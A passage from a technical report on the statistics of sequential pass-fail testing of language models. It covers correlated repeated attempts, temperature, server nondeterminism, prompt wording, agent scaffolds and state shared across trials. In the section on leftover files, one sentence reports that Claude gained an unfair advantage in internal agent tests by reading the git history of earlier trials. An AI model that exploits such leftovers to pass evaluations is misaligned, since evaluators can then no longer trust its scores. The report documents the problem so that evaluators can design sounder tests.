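| 0.50 | 12.0% | 23.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 37.8% |

At a correlation of 0.05, a second attempt per item raises the error rates only slightly, but a test that makes every attempt on one item has almost four times its intended false-pass rate. An evaluator who hasn't measured the residual correlation can't assume that a particular test belongs in the upper rows.

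Dividing the test's evidence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the factor by which correlation reduces the effective number of attempts, gives a quick estimate of the error rates. In the example, a lead of six makes a pass verdict e^3 times as probable at +0.5 as at −0.5 if attempts are independent, and roughly e^(3/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)) times as probable if they are correlated. For five attempts per item and a correlation of 0.16, the estimated false-pass rate is 13.8%, compared with 12.4% in the table. The estimate tends to be somewhat too high because the test can stop partway through an item.

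The total correlation applies to an uncalibrated test, so such a test is likely to be further down the table. Zhou and colleagues found a median total correlation of 0.744 within problems. If an evaluator drew such problems at random and ran each twice, a model with a mean success rate of 0.3775 would wrongly pass 15% of the time.

### Why the test also stops too early

Repeated attempts do less harm in a test with a fixed number of items. Without repeats, the fixed-length version of the example passes a model that succeeds on most of 43 items, and it holds both error rates to about 5%. If an evaluator runs every item ten times and a model always gives the same result on an item, the extra attempts change neither the majority nor the error rates, because the test still covers 43 different items.

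In a sequential test, the same repeats reduce the number of different items. Six passes on one such item bring the sum to 3, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the stronger ability. The true odds are 1.65 to 1, because the six attempts contain only one independent result. The test still stops, before reaching other items that might correct the mistake.

A fixed-length test has a similar problem if the evaluator calculates statistical significance from pooled attempts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The paper's test uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the compressed version does worse on 30 of these items and better on 20. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this extreme would occur about 10% of the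 time. Counting ten identical runs as separate data would raise the totals to 300 and 200 and lower that probability to about 5 in a million. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the attempts on each item before comparing the two versions.

Lowering the nominal error rate doesn't solve the problem. A nominal rate of 0.1% raises the required lead in the worked example from 6 to 14. With five attempts per item and a residual correlation of 1, the test then needs a lead of three items, so the false-pass rate is still 18.2%. If the test can stay on one item indefinitely, the rate remains at 37.8% however strict the limits are, because the model repeats the same result until the sum reaches a limit.

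Adaptive item selection makes this worse if the test can reuse items. Many adaptive tests choose the item that is most informative at the bar. A response doesn't change an item's difficulty, so the same item remains the most informative and the rule keeps selecting it. This produces the error rates in the last column of the table. A rule that follows the current ability estimate moves to harder items after passes and easier ones after fails, but it may still return repeatedly to a few items near the bar.

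A test that stays on one item measures whether the model's chance of passing that item is above or below 50%, and a weak model can be above 50% on many items. Suppose its success probability is 0.571 on half the items and 0.184 on the other half, which gives the usual mean of 0.3775 and a residual correlation of 0.16. On an item from the first half, the model has an 85% chance of getting six passes ahead before it falls six behind, while on an item from the second half it almost never does. The overall false-pass rate is 42%, compared with 28% for a beta distribution with the same correlation. It is also higher than the rate for a model that always passes or always fails each item.

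### One fixed task or a domain of tasks

The 42% error rate applies to a verdict about the model's general ability. If the verdict were about the favourable item alone, most of those passes would be correct, because the model succeeds on that item more than half the time. Whether an evaluator can count attempts as separate responses therefore depends on what the verdict is meant to cover.

Attempts are the right unit for testing whether a model passes one particular task at a given rate, because they are independent given p_ij. An SPRT that compares success rates of 0.3775 and 0.6225 on one item has a 4.7% error rate, the same as in the original example, because the item's particular characteristics are part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

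*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the SPRT in this way to check whether a change to an AI agent has made it worse. The unit of testing is a scenario, such as one customer request, which the agent runs repeatedly. In the main example, the test compares a required success rate of 90% with a degraded rate of 80%. It has a nominal 5% chance of failing an agent at 90% and a nominal 10% chance of passing one at 80%.

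The sample sizes printed for this example don't match the paper's formulas. The paper gives 109 runs for a fixed-length test, and averages of 52 runs for a sound agent and 34 for a degraded one. Its formulas give about 190, 54 and 54, respectively. The 190 is also too high, because its formula includes a factor of two meant for comparing two samples. A fixed-length test of one agent against a known threshold needs about 100 runs by the usual normal approximation, so the sequential test saves a little under half of the runs on average.

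In Bhardwaj's experiments, the SPRT used 22 runs and the fixed-length test used 100. Every run passed for every model and scenario, so the sum rose by the same amount after each run and the test always stopped at the same point. This shows how quickly the test can approve an agent that never fails, but not how often it would approve a degraded one.

The attempts must still be fresh and the model must not change during testing, so Bhardwaj recommends randomizing the order of trials and keeping the testing period short. A collection of scenarios passes only if every scenario in it passes, so the verdict applies only to those scenarios.

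*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also applies the SPRT to repeated answers to a single question, but to find the model's most frequent answer rather than to grade it. The test assumes that each answer is an independent draw from fixed probabilities, and checks whether the most frequent answer is really more probable than the runner-up. Compared with always taking 40 answers, it used 64% to 89% fewer tokens in five combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points in four of these and was 10 points higher in the fifth, which used a set of 30 mathematics problems.

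*ConSol* uses the right unit, but its settings remove almost all of the SPRT's guarantee. Lee and colleagues compare a probability of 0.5 with one of 0.5001, at α = 0.05 and β = 0.949976. Wald's upper bound on the false positive rate, α/(1 − β), is then 99.95%. In practice, the rule stops when the leading answer is three ahead of the next. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, this rule picks the more frequent one 98.5% of the time. With a 60–40 split, it does so only 77% of the time. The method works well because reasoning models usually have one dominant answer.

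To reach a verdict about a domain of tasks, such as programming problems of a certain kind, an evaluator must count items rather than attempts, because the question is how the model would do on problems outside the test. Running one problem a hundred times can make the result for that problem more certain, but it provides little information about other problems. The false-pass rates in the tables apply when items are the unit.

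Many benchmark scores fall between these two cases, because an evaluator may want the average success rate on a fixed list of problems. Zhou and colleagues show that, on the same data, pooling all runs gives intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems but about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed list.

A sequential test can handle the fixed list if, before each attempt, the evaluator draws an item at random from the whole list, including items already used. Each result is then an independent trial whose chance of success is the list's average, even if the model always passes some items and always fails the others. The model can't gain several points in a row simply because the test has stayed on an item it always passes. The evaluator doesn't need to know the correlation for the SPRT's guarantee to hold, but the guarantee covers only the average over the list, not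 other items in the domain.

### Evidence from tests of people

Tests for people often include items whose responses are related even among examinees of equal ability. In a 1997 study that seems reassuring, Spray and colleagues simulated such a test, using an SPRT that assumed a single ability although its items required two.

The simulation used a bank of 360 items from six versions of a mathematics examination. It varied how strongly the second ability affected the responses, whether the two abilities were correlated, and where the passing standard lay. Some tests could stop at any point, while others had to use between 60 and 120 items. For each combination, the simulation classified 100,000 examinees at nominal error rates of 5% for both false passes and false fails.

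The second ability raised the error rates only slightly. When tests could stop at any point, the total rate of wrong classifications averaged 5.6% for the banks with the strongest second ability and 4.2% for the others. In the most realistic tests, which also limited how often each item appeared, the averages were between 3.9% and 4.1%. The worst of the 54 combinations had a total error rate of 7.1%. In every combination, false passes were at most 5.2% of examinees and false fails at most 4.8%.

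Like the accuracies in Eggen's simulation, these percentages are averages over a whole population, so they don't establish that the test's guarantee holds for examinees near the bar. Even if it does, the result doesn't justify counting repeated attempts as items, because the simulated examinees answered a different item each time. Suppose the two abilities were algebra and geometry. A student unusually good at geometry would gain on some items and lose on others, and a long test would include both. Repeating one geometry item would give the student the same advantage every time.

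The test was also supposed to measure the second ability. Spray and colleagues defined a competent examinee by the expected share of correct answers over the whole bank, which depended on both abilities, so an examinee with a high second ability deserved some credit for it. A language model that happens to have seen one problem in training has no comparable advantage on the rest of the domain, so a test that counts its success on that problem ten times credits the model with an ability it doesn't have.

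A closer comparison is a testlet, a group of questions about the same text or other material. An examinee who misunderstands the text may get several questions wrong. The book chapter *What's a testlet* describes how each question an examiner adds about a 250-word passage therefore provides less independent information than the one before, until another is not worth asking.

Lu (2010), in *Impacts of Local Item Dependence of Testlet Items with the Multistage Tests*, simulated how dependence between questions affects pass-fail decisions in multistage tests, which choose whole blocks of questions according to earlier results. Lu varied the share of questions in testlets, the strength of the dependence, the position of the testlets and the length of the test. Decisions became less accurate as the dependence grew stronger or testlets made up more of the test, and estimates of ability were also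 less accurate when the test was short. The position of the testlets made little difference.

Lu also compared a standard model that left out the dependence with one that allowed for it. Precision was greater under the standard model, but Lu concludes that it was inflated. In an SPRT, this inflation would end the test early, because the stopping rule relies on the same overstated evidence.

Questions about a shared text still differ, so an examinee can misread one sentence and answer the other questions correctly. In Ersan Cinar's simulations (*The Impact of Local Item Dependence on Computer Adaptive Testing*, 2022), adaptive tests estimated ability better when they could select individual questions within a testlet as well as the testlet itself. Repeated attempts at one item leave no such choice, because they share the whole question, including its difficulty, wording and any resemblance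 to the model's training data.

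## How temperature and prompt wording change the success probabilities

The error rates above apply if a model of a given ability passes, on average, the share of attempts that the item bank predicts. Changing the temperature or prompt wording can raise or lower that average. The test may then exceed its nominal error rates even if the model attempts each item only once.

### Temperature in a one-token answer

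A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The standard formula for turning logits into probabilities divides each logit by the temperature T, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1 (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*).

Suppose an item needs only one token, and only two tokens have any real chance, one right and one wrong. If g is the logit of the right token minus the logit of the wrong one, the chance of success is

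P = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)).

With a gap of −0.4, the model scores the wrong token slightly higher than the right one. It passes with probability 0.40 at T = 1, 0.31 at T = 0.5 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. With a gap of +0.4, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.69 and 0.98. Lowering the temperature makes the model pass more consistently when the gap is positive and fail more consistently when it is negative.

This is the Rasch formula with g/T in place of θ − b. If the Rasch curve holds at T = 1, the items follow a two-parameter model at any other temperature, in which every item has discrimination 1/T. Halving the temperature doubles the effect of the difference between ability and difficulty. Item curves calibrated at one temperature are therefore wrong at another, even though the items' difficulties have not changed.

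The effect of temperature on the error rates depends on how difficult the items are. In the worked example, every item's difficulty equals the bar, and the weak model has ability −0.5. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reduces the model's chance of passing an item from 37.8% to 26.9%, and its chance of wrongly passing the test from 4.7% to 0.2%. At T = 2, these chances are 43.8% and 18.2%.

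Lowering the temperature looks safe in this example only because the items are at the bar. If they were all easier, with b = −1, the weak model would be more likely to pass an item than to fail it, so a lower temperature would help it. At T = 0.5 it would pass 73.1% of items, whereas the calibrated curves predict 62.2% for a weak model and 81.8% for a strong one. This rate is almost exactly where the evidence for the two abilities balances, and the test would wrongly pass the weak model slightly more than half the time. On items that are too hard, with b = +1, the same change would make the test fail the strong model just as often.

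If this formula held for real tasks, the evaluator could correct for a difference between the calibration and test temperatures just by multiplying every item's discrimination by the calibration temperature divided by the test temperature.

### Why long answers don't follow the formula

Most items in current benchmarks need far more than one token. One item might need a solution of 100 tokens that all have to be correct, where each correct token's logit is 6 higher than that of its only alternative. Another might need the same 100 tokens but begin with a choice where the model slightly prefers the wrong option, with the same gap of −0.4 as before.

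| Temperature | One choice, gap −0.4 | 100 tokens, gap +6 each | The choice and then the 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

In the one-token formula, a higher temperature always moves the chance of success towards 50% and never past it. On the 100-token item, the success rate falls from near certainty to almost nothing as temperature rises, because small risks at each token add up. On the last item, the model needs some randomness to avoid the wrong first choice, but too much ruins the rest of the solution.

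A wrong step is less likely to ruin a real solution, since a model can correct a mistake and several routes can lead to the right answer. The success curves for real solutions still look like the last two columns. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate either started at 1 and fell towards zero as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

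Some questions in the second group had their highest success rate at a temperature very close to zero, and these tended to be easy. The model's most probable answer was wrong, but with a little randomness the model answered correctly most of the time. In the one-token formula, a question the model fails at temperature zero can never have a success rate above 50%.

An evaluator therefore can't correct an item bank for temperature with a single factor. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 makes some items easier for a model and others harder, and the pattern differs between models. The reliable fix is to rerun the reference models at the test's temperature. Orly and colleagues also found that the best temperature for succeeding at least once in k attempts depends on k, so no single temperature is neutral for all uses of an item.

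### Measured effects on accuracy

Moderate temperatures usually change a model's average score on a whole benchmark only slightly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median difference between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70 points. The 2-point difference probably overstates the effect of temperature, because the highest of four noisy scores would exceed the lowest even if temperature had no effect.

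Older results are similar. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found, as earlier work had, that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on performance on multiple-choice questions. At a temperature of 1.5, however, models struggled with programming and grade-school mathematics problems.

A 2-point difference matters little when comparing models that are far apart, but it can matter near a bar. If a new temperature raised the weak model's success rate in the worked example from 37.8% to 39.8%, its false-pass rate would rise from 4.7% to 7.6%. In the stricter version of the test, with abilities of ±0.25 and a required lead of 12, the same change would raise the false-pass rate from 4.7% to 11.6%. Test settings therefore have to match those of the calibration more closely when the indifference zone is narrower.

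The average effect can also be small when individual items change a lot in opposite directions. These changes mostly cancel in a test that uses many different items once each, but not in one that repeats a few items many times.

Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for some of the newest models. According to the AWS documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature for these Anthropic models must be 1.0 or left unset. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 either. The study ran GPT-5 three times to write test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

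A fixed temperature prevents one kind of drift during a test, but it also makes some item banks unusable. If a bank's reference models all ran at temperature zero, nobody can run Claude Fable 5 under the same conditions. Other settings can still be changed. Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and an evaluator who changes the level partway through a test has no reason to expect the same success probabilities.

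### Greedy decoding and repeated answers

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. If the computation is exact, repeated attempts are identical. Counting ten greedy attempts per item as ten responses therefore produces the worst case in the earlier tables.

A sequential test can still be valid under greedy decoding. Each p_ij is then 0 or 1, so one attempt per item is enough, and the Rasch curve describes the share of items of a given difficulty that the model passes. Because sampling adds no randomness, the slope of the curve comes entirely from the particular strengths and weaknesses of individual models. This is another reason why a curve fitted to greedy answers may not hold for sampled ones. Longjohn and colleagues point out that deterministic outputs can also miss behaviour that appears when people use a model with random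 sampling.

Repeated greedy answers from real servers often differ. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. GPT-4o, answering 100 college mathematics questions after five worked examples, got 44 right in every run, 12 wrong in every run, and the other 44 right in only some runs. These counts imply a total correlation between attempts of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, whereas identical attempts would have a correlation of 1.

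The models themselves were probably not the source of this variation. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, it gave the same answers every time.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines traced the main cause. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The rounding errors in one user's request therefore depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny error can change which one has the higher logit, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

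Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with 1,000 requests to a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman. At temperature zero, the model produced 80 different texts, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. The responses diverged at the next token, where 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". After the company replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

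The effect on accuracy varies greatly. *Detent* (2026) tested a standard server at three levels of load on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. One Qwen3 model scored 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%. Differences this small would hardly affect a sequential test.

Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, about the same as if a fair coin toss had decided each problem (9.1 points). On 500 easier problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With a 32-bit format, the variation disappeared on the 30 problems and almost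 disappeared on the 500, but it needs twice the memory and time.

Thirty problems and 12 combinations are too few to estimate the 9 points precisely. Still, the result shows that a single greedy run of a reasoning model can be as uncertain as a sampled one. It also shows that repeated greedy attempts are hard to interpret, because their correlation depends on the hardware and on other people's requests, neither of which the evaluator controls. Attempts may be nearly identical if sent at the same moment but differ if sent hours apart.

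Rounding errors matter less to a test at higher temperatures, because a small change in a token's probability has less effect when the software is already choosing at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across chips and batch sizes and found that rounding errors mostly alter those between 0.2 and 0.8. Yuan and colleagues measured average accuracy at temperature 0.7, using 64 runs of the same 30 competition problems in each of six hardware settings. In the BF16 format, the standard deviation between settings was at most 0.9 points. With that many independent attempts, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so these data are not evidence that the hardware changed the success probabilities.

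An evaluator who wants several attempts per item should sample at a positive temperature with fixed settings, so that the randomness is deliberate. Repeating greedy attempts and relying on server noise to vary them gives a mixture of copies and fresh attempts in unknown proportions.

### Prompt wording as a second random draw

The evaluator also chooses the phrasing of the instructions, the layout of the question and the worked examples. These choices, here called the wording, are another reason a model may do better or worse than the bank predicts. If many wordings would have been equally reasonable, the one used is in effect a random draw from them.

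Suppose an evaluator uses one wording for the whole test, and it happens to suit the model. Every response then has a better chance of success than it would with an average wording. Adding items doesn't remove this advantage, because the new items use the same wording. If the evaluator draws a new wording for every item, the effects of favourable and unfavourable wordings average out as items are added, as differences between the items do.

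A formula covers both designs and those in between. Let s be the average success rate over all items and wordings. Let V be the variance between wordings, meaning how much the average over all items changes from one wording to another. The evaluator draws n items and K wordings at random, uses each wording for an equal share of the items, and makes one attempt per item. Two results with the same wording have covariance V, and two with different wordings have covariance zero. The variance of the observed success rate is therefore

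V/K + (s(1 − s) − V)/n.

If the whole test uses one wording, K = 1 and the variance never falls below V. If each item uses a new wording, K = n and the formula reduces to s(1 − s)/n, the usual variance for independent results.

Take s = 0.5, and suppose that the average success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between wordings, so that V = 0.0025. The standard deviation of the observed rate, in percentage points, is then:

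| Items | One wording | Five wordings | New wording for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The effective-number formula applies here too, with the wording in place of the household. The results on two different items with the same wording have a correlation of V/(s(1 − s)), which is 0.01 here. Because of this correlation, the effective number of independent items in a test with a single wording can't exceed 100, however many items the evaluator adds.

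A sequential test with one wording has the same problem. Suppose half of all wordings raise the weak model's success rate in the worked example by 5 points and half lower it by the same amount. If the evaluator picks one wording for the whole test, the false-pass rate is 14.8% with a favourable wording and 1.3% with an unfavourable one, or 8.0% on average. With shifts of 10 points, the average is 18.6%. Lowering the nominal false-pass rate to 0.1%, which requires a lead of 14, gives only partial protection, since shifts of 10 points still produce false passes 11% of the time.

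If the evaluator instead draws a new wording for every new item, the weak model passes each item independently with probability 0.3775. The false-pass rate is then 4.7%, as in the original example, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate V.

Calibration removes part of the problem. If the reference models used the same wording as the test, and it made an item harder for all of them, the item's estimated difficulty already includes the effect. For a calibrated test, V should therefore measure only the candidate's own reaction to the wording, such as a habit of misreading one instruction that other models follow. The calibration and the test also have to use the same set of wordings. Drawing wordings at random doesn't help if the item difficulties were estimated under a single, unusually easy one.

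### Repeated attempts under different wordings

An evaluator who runs an item several times can also change the wording between attempts. The probability p_ij is then an average over wordings. Suppose a model passes an item 90% of the time with half of the wordings and 30% of the time with the others. If the evaluator draws a wording at random for each attempt, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and the attempts are independent given this average.

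If all ten attempts use the same randomly chosen wording, the success rate is near either 0.9 or 0.3. The correlation between attempts is then 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, so ten attempts give only as much information about the average of 0.6 as 2.3 independent ones. Choosing a new random wording for each attempt makes all ten independent and requires no extra attempts.

Changing the prompt's wording removes only the part of the residual correlation that comes from the wording. If the model saw the problem in training, for example, any advantage from that would remain under most wordings.

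For some verdicts, testing with a single wording is the right choice. A company that will deploy a model with one fixed prompt wants to know how well the model works with that prompt, and an average over other prompts wouldn't measure that. The test should then treat the wording's effect as part of the model's ability, just as a verdict about one fixed task includes the effects of that task's particular features.

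### Wording effects that come from the grader

A change in prompt wording can lower the measured pass rate even when the model chooses the same answers. For example, a new instruction may lead it to write "B is correct" where it used to write "Answer: B". A grader that searches for "Answer: B" would then mark a right answer as a fail.

A model's outputs often differ in form even when the prompt wording stays the same. In experiments by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the logical-deduction questions but wrote exactly the same text on only 36.8% of them. The researchers warn that their method of extracting answers relied on many hard-coded rules, so other outputs might not give the same accuracies.

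Whether the effect of wording comes from the model or the grader doesn't change the sequential test's error rates, since the test only receives passes and fails, but it does change how to fix the problem. If the grader makes mistakes on unusual formats, a better grader would remove them, while using more wordings would average them out but leave the average success rate too low. An evaluator can separate the two sources by having a second, more flexible grader mark the same responses. If most of the difference between wordings disappears, that portion came from the first grader.

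To estimate V, the evaluator runs several wordings on the same items and computes the variance of their average scores. Chance makes these averages differ even if the wording has no effect, so the evaluator has to subtract the variance expected from chance. The estimate will be rough with only a few wordings. Five wordings give four degrees of freedom, and V could easily be half or twice the estimate.

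### Scaffolds on agent leaderboards

For AI agents, the scaffold around the model affects the success probabilities, as the prompt wording does. A test usually uses the same scaffold throughout, so any advantage it gives a model affects every response.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, published in October 2026, estimated how much scaffolds matter from 29,923 runs on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The analysis expresses the log-odds of success as a sum of random effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. It then asks how reliably a benchmark would rank the models if someone repeated it with other tasks and scaffolds:

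reliability = M / (M + TM/n + MS/a + E/(na)).

M is the variance between models, TM the variance from different models being better at different tasks, MS the variance from different models working better with different scaffolds, and E the remaining variance. n is the number of tasks and a is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n but doesn't change MS/a, which corresponds to V/K in the formula for wordings.

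On these benchmarks, the MS term was often large. Reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability for ranking model-scaffold combinations was higher, from 0.935 to 0.994, because a model's good fit with a scaffold then counted as part of the result.

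A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect their ranking, so the formula leaves it out. But it does affect pass-fail results, because raising every model's success rate by 10 points lets more models reach a fixed threshold. Accordingly, the paper finds that scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. Calibrating a test against reference models that used the same scaffold can correct for this shared effect, but not for how well the scaffold suits the particular candidate.

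The analysis also gives an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore solve different tasks, and an evaluator who switches scaffolds during a sequential test changes many of the success probabilities at once.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Even at the upper end of that interval, a model could still do well with one scaffold and poorly with another.

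## Attempts that share feedback, state or a grader

Fresh attempts at an item are independent once p_ij is known, unless one attempt can influence another or something outside the model affects several of them together. In either case, it would be wrong to multiply the probabilities of the results, even if the evaluator knew p_ij exactly.

The beta-binomial model treats attempts as exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same passes and fails is equally likely. Only some shared influences violate this assumption.

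| What the attempts share | Correlation when p_ij is known | Does order matter? | Does an exchangeable model apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages from earlier attempts | Negative if they help the model correct a fail, positive if it builds on the mistake | Yes | No |
| Files or memory left by earlier attempts | Either | Yes | No |
| One saved beginning | Positive | No | Yes |
| A provider's model that changes over time | Positive within a session | Yes, between sessions | Only within a session |
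| A stored copy of one response | 1 | No | Yes, but the copies are one attempt |
| A grading fault on the item | Positive | No | Yes, for the grader's verdicts |

### Feedback and retries

A coding agent that sees which test its last attempt failed can fix the error. A fail then makes a pass on the next attempt more likely, so the two results are negatively correlated. The beta-binomial model can't represent this, because variation in p_ij creates only positive correlation.

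In the worked example, suppose the evaluator allows one retry after each fail, shows the model its error, and counts both attempts. If seeing the error raises a model's ability on the retry by 0.5 units, the weak model passes a retry with probability 0.5 instead of 0.378, and its false-pass rate rises from 4.7% to 11.3%. Strong models also benefit, so false fails become rarer and the test becomes more lenient.

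Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Item Response Theory Model for Multiple Resubmissions*, put this improvement into the response curve. On attempt t, the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b + (t − 1)γ))),

where γ is the person's gain per resubmission. They fitted the model to 180 students in an introductory Python course, who could see which test cases had failed and resubmit without limit. The correlation between ability and γ was only 0.17, so a student's first attempts were a poor guide to how much feedback would help. If the same is true of language models, an item bank calibrated on first attempts can't predict their retries.

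Answer-until-correct tests, which let an examinee keep choosing until the answer is right, have the same feature. A student guessing blindly among four options succeeds with probability 1/4 at first, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1, because each wrong answer eliminates an option. Sequential item response models therefore give each retry its own success probability, H_t. The chance that the first success comes on attempt t is

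(1 − H_1) × … × (1 − H_{t−1}) × H_t.

Feedback inside a run is less of a problem if the evaluator counts the whole run as one attempt, but the calibration must then include the same feedback. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool that scored their current submission against a reference solution. The tool raised both tested models' scores on all four scientific tasks.

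### Files and memory that carry over

Anything an attempt leaves behind can also act as feedback for later attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials. If that history contains a correct solution, later attempts are more likely to pass.

Unfinished work can have the opposite effect. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five agents from files that another agent had submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed. On DeepSWE, one of the two benchmarks, the typical inherited solution already passed 98.4% of those tests, yet the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch. In 58.9% to 88.2% of their failed runs, exactly the same tests failed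 at the end as at the start. The inherited work came from other models, so these figures don't directly measure how an agent responds to its own unfinished work, but they show how one failure can make the next more likely (a positive correlation).

When two runs share a service, their order can affect whether one fails. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls, without a model, on a shared service. The first run requested a change that the service applied after a delay of up to 250 milliseconds. In 150 of 200 pairs, the change took effect during the second run and made it fail. This never happened when the order was reversed, when the runs stored their data separately, or when the evaluator waited for the change and then checked that the reset had worked.

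A partial reset may leave behind state that affects later attempts. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud service cleared only the working directory when it reused a container, the isolated environment in which an agent runs, so installed packages and temporary files remained. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), agents built 198 software tasks. In 108 of them, a stage that had worked in the agent's own container failed in a fresh one, most often because something the agent had installed or left behind was missing.

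### Models in which one response affects the next

Marais and Andrich distinguished two ways that responses can depend on one another. *The effectiveness of weighted least squares means and variance adjusted based fit* (Han, 2022) describes both for the Rasch model. Under trait dependence, a group of responses shares an extra ability θ′ specific to that group, so the ability θ becomes θ + cθ′, where c sets the influence of θ′. Under response dependence, the result on one item changes the difficulty of the next from b to b − d after a pass, or to b + d after a fail.

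If each group consists of the attempts at one item, trait dependence produces the residual correlation described in the earlier sections. Leftover files and error messages produce response dependence. In *Quantifying Response Dependence Between Two Dichotomous Items Using the Rasch Model*, Andrich and Kreiner estimate the size of response dependence, d, as the change in the second item's difficulty, so evaluators can express the effect of a leftover file in the same units as ability. A negative d describes feedback that helps most after a fail.

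Spray and Ackerman (1987), in *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality*, use a two-state Markov chain, in which the next result depends on the past only through the latest result. If P is the probability on the item's curve, the chance of a pass is

- after a fail: αP;
- after a pass: 1 − β(1 − P).

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. Responses are independent if both are 1, and each response repeats the previous one if both are 0. With α = β = 0.5 and P = 0.378, the chance of a pass is 0.19 after a fail and 0.69 after a pass.

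Neighbouring attempts then have a correlation of 0.5, attempts two apart 0.25 and attempts three apart 0.125. In an exchangeable model, all pairs have the same correlation. A hundred attempts in this Markov chain are therefore equivalent to about 34 independent ones, compared with 2 in an exchangeable model with a correlation of 0.5. If the sequential test in the worked example makes all its attempts on one item, its false-pass rate is 23% under the Markov chain and 36% under the beta-binomial model.

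Spray and Ackerman simulated tests of 50 items and found that mild dependence between responses hardly affected estimates of ability. They worried more about short adaptive tests, in which dependent responses can make up a larger share of the evidence. Sequential tests have the same weakness because they are designed to stop early.

Standard measures of overall fit may miss response dependence. In Han's simulations, the three measures reliably detected trait dependence, but two of them indicated a perfect fit in almost every condition with response dependence. Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence* that models with several abilities can be empirically indistinguishable from models with one ability and dependent responses. Evaluators of language models have an advantage because they can reset the environment or change the order and see whether the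 dependence disappears.

### Shared beginnings and changing servers

To save money, an evaluator may run an agent partway through a task, save its state, and start several attempts from there. The shared beginning makes their results more alike, as shared prompt wording does. If half of all possible beginnings lead to success 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, ten attempts from the same beginning are worth about 1.5 independent attempts for estimating the average success rate.

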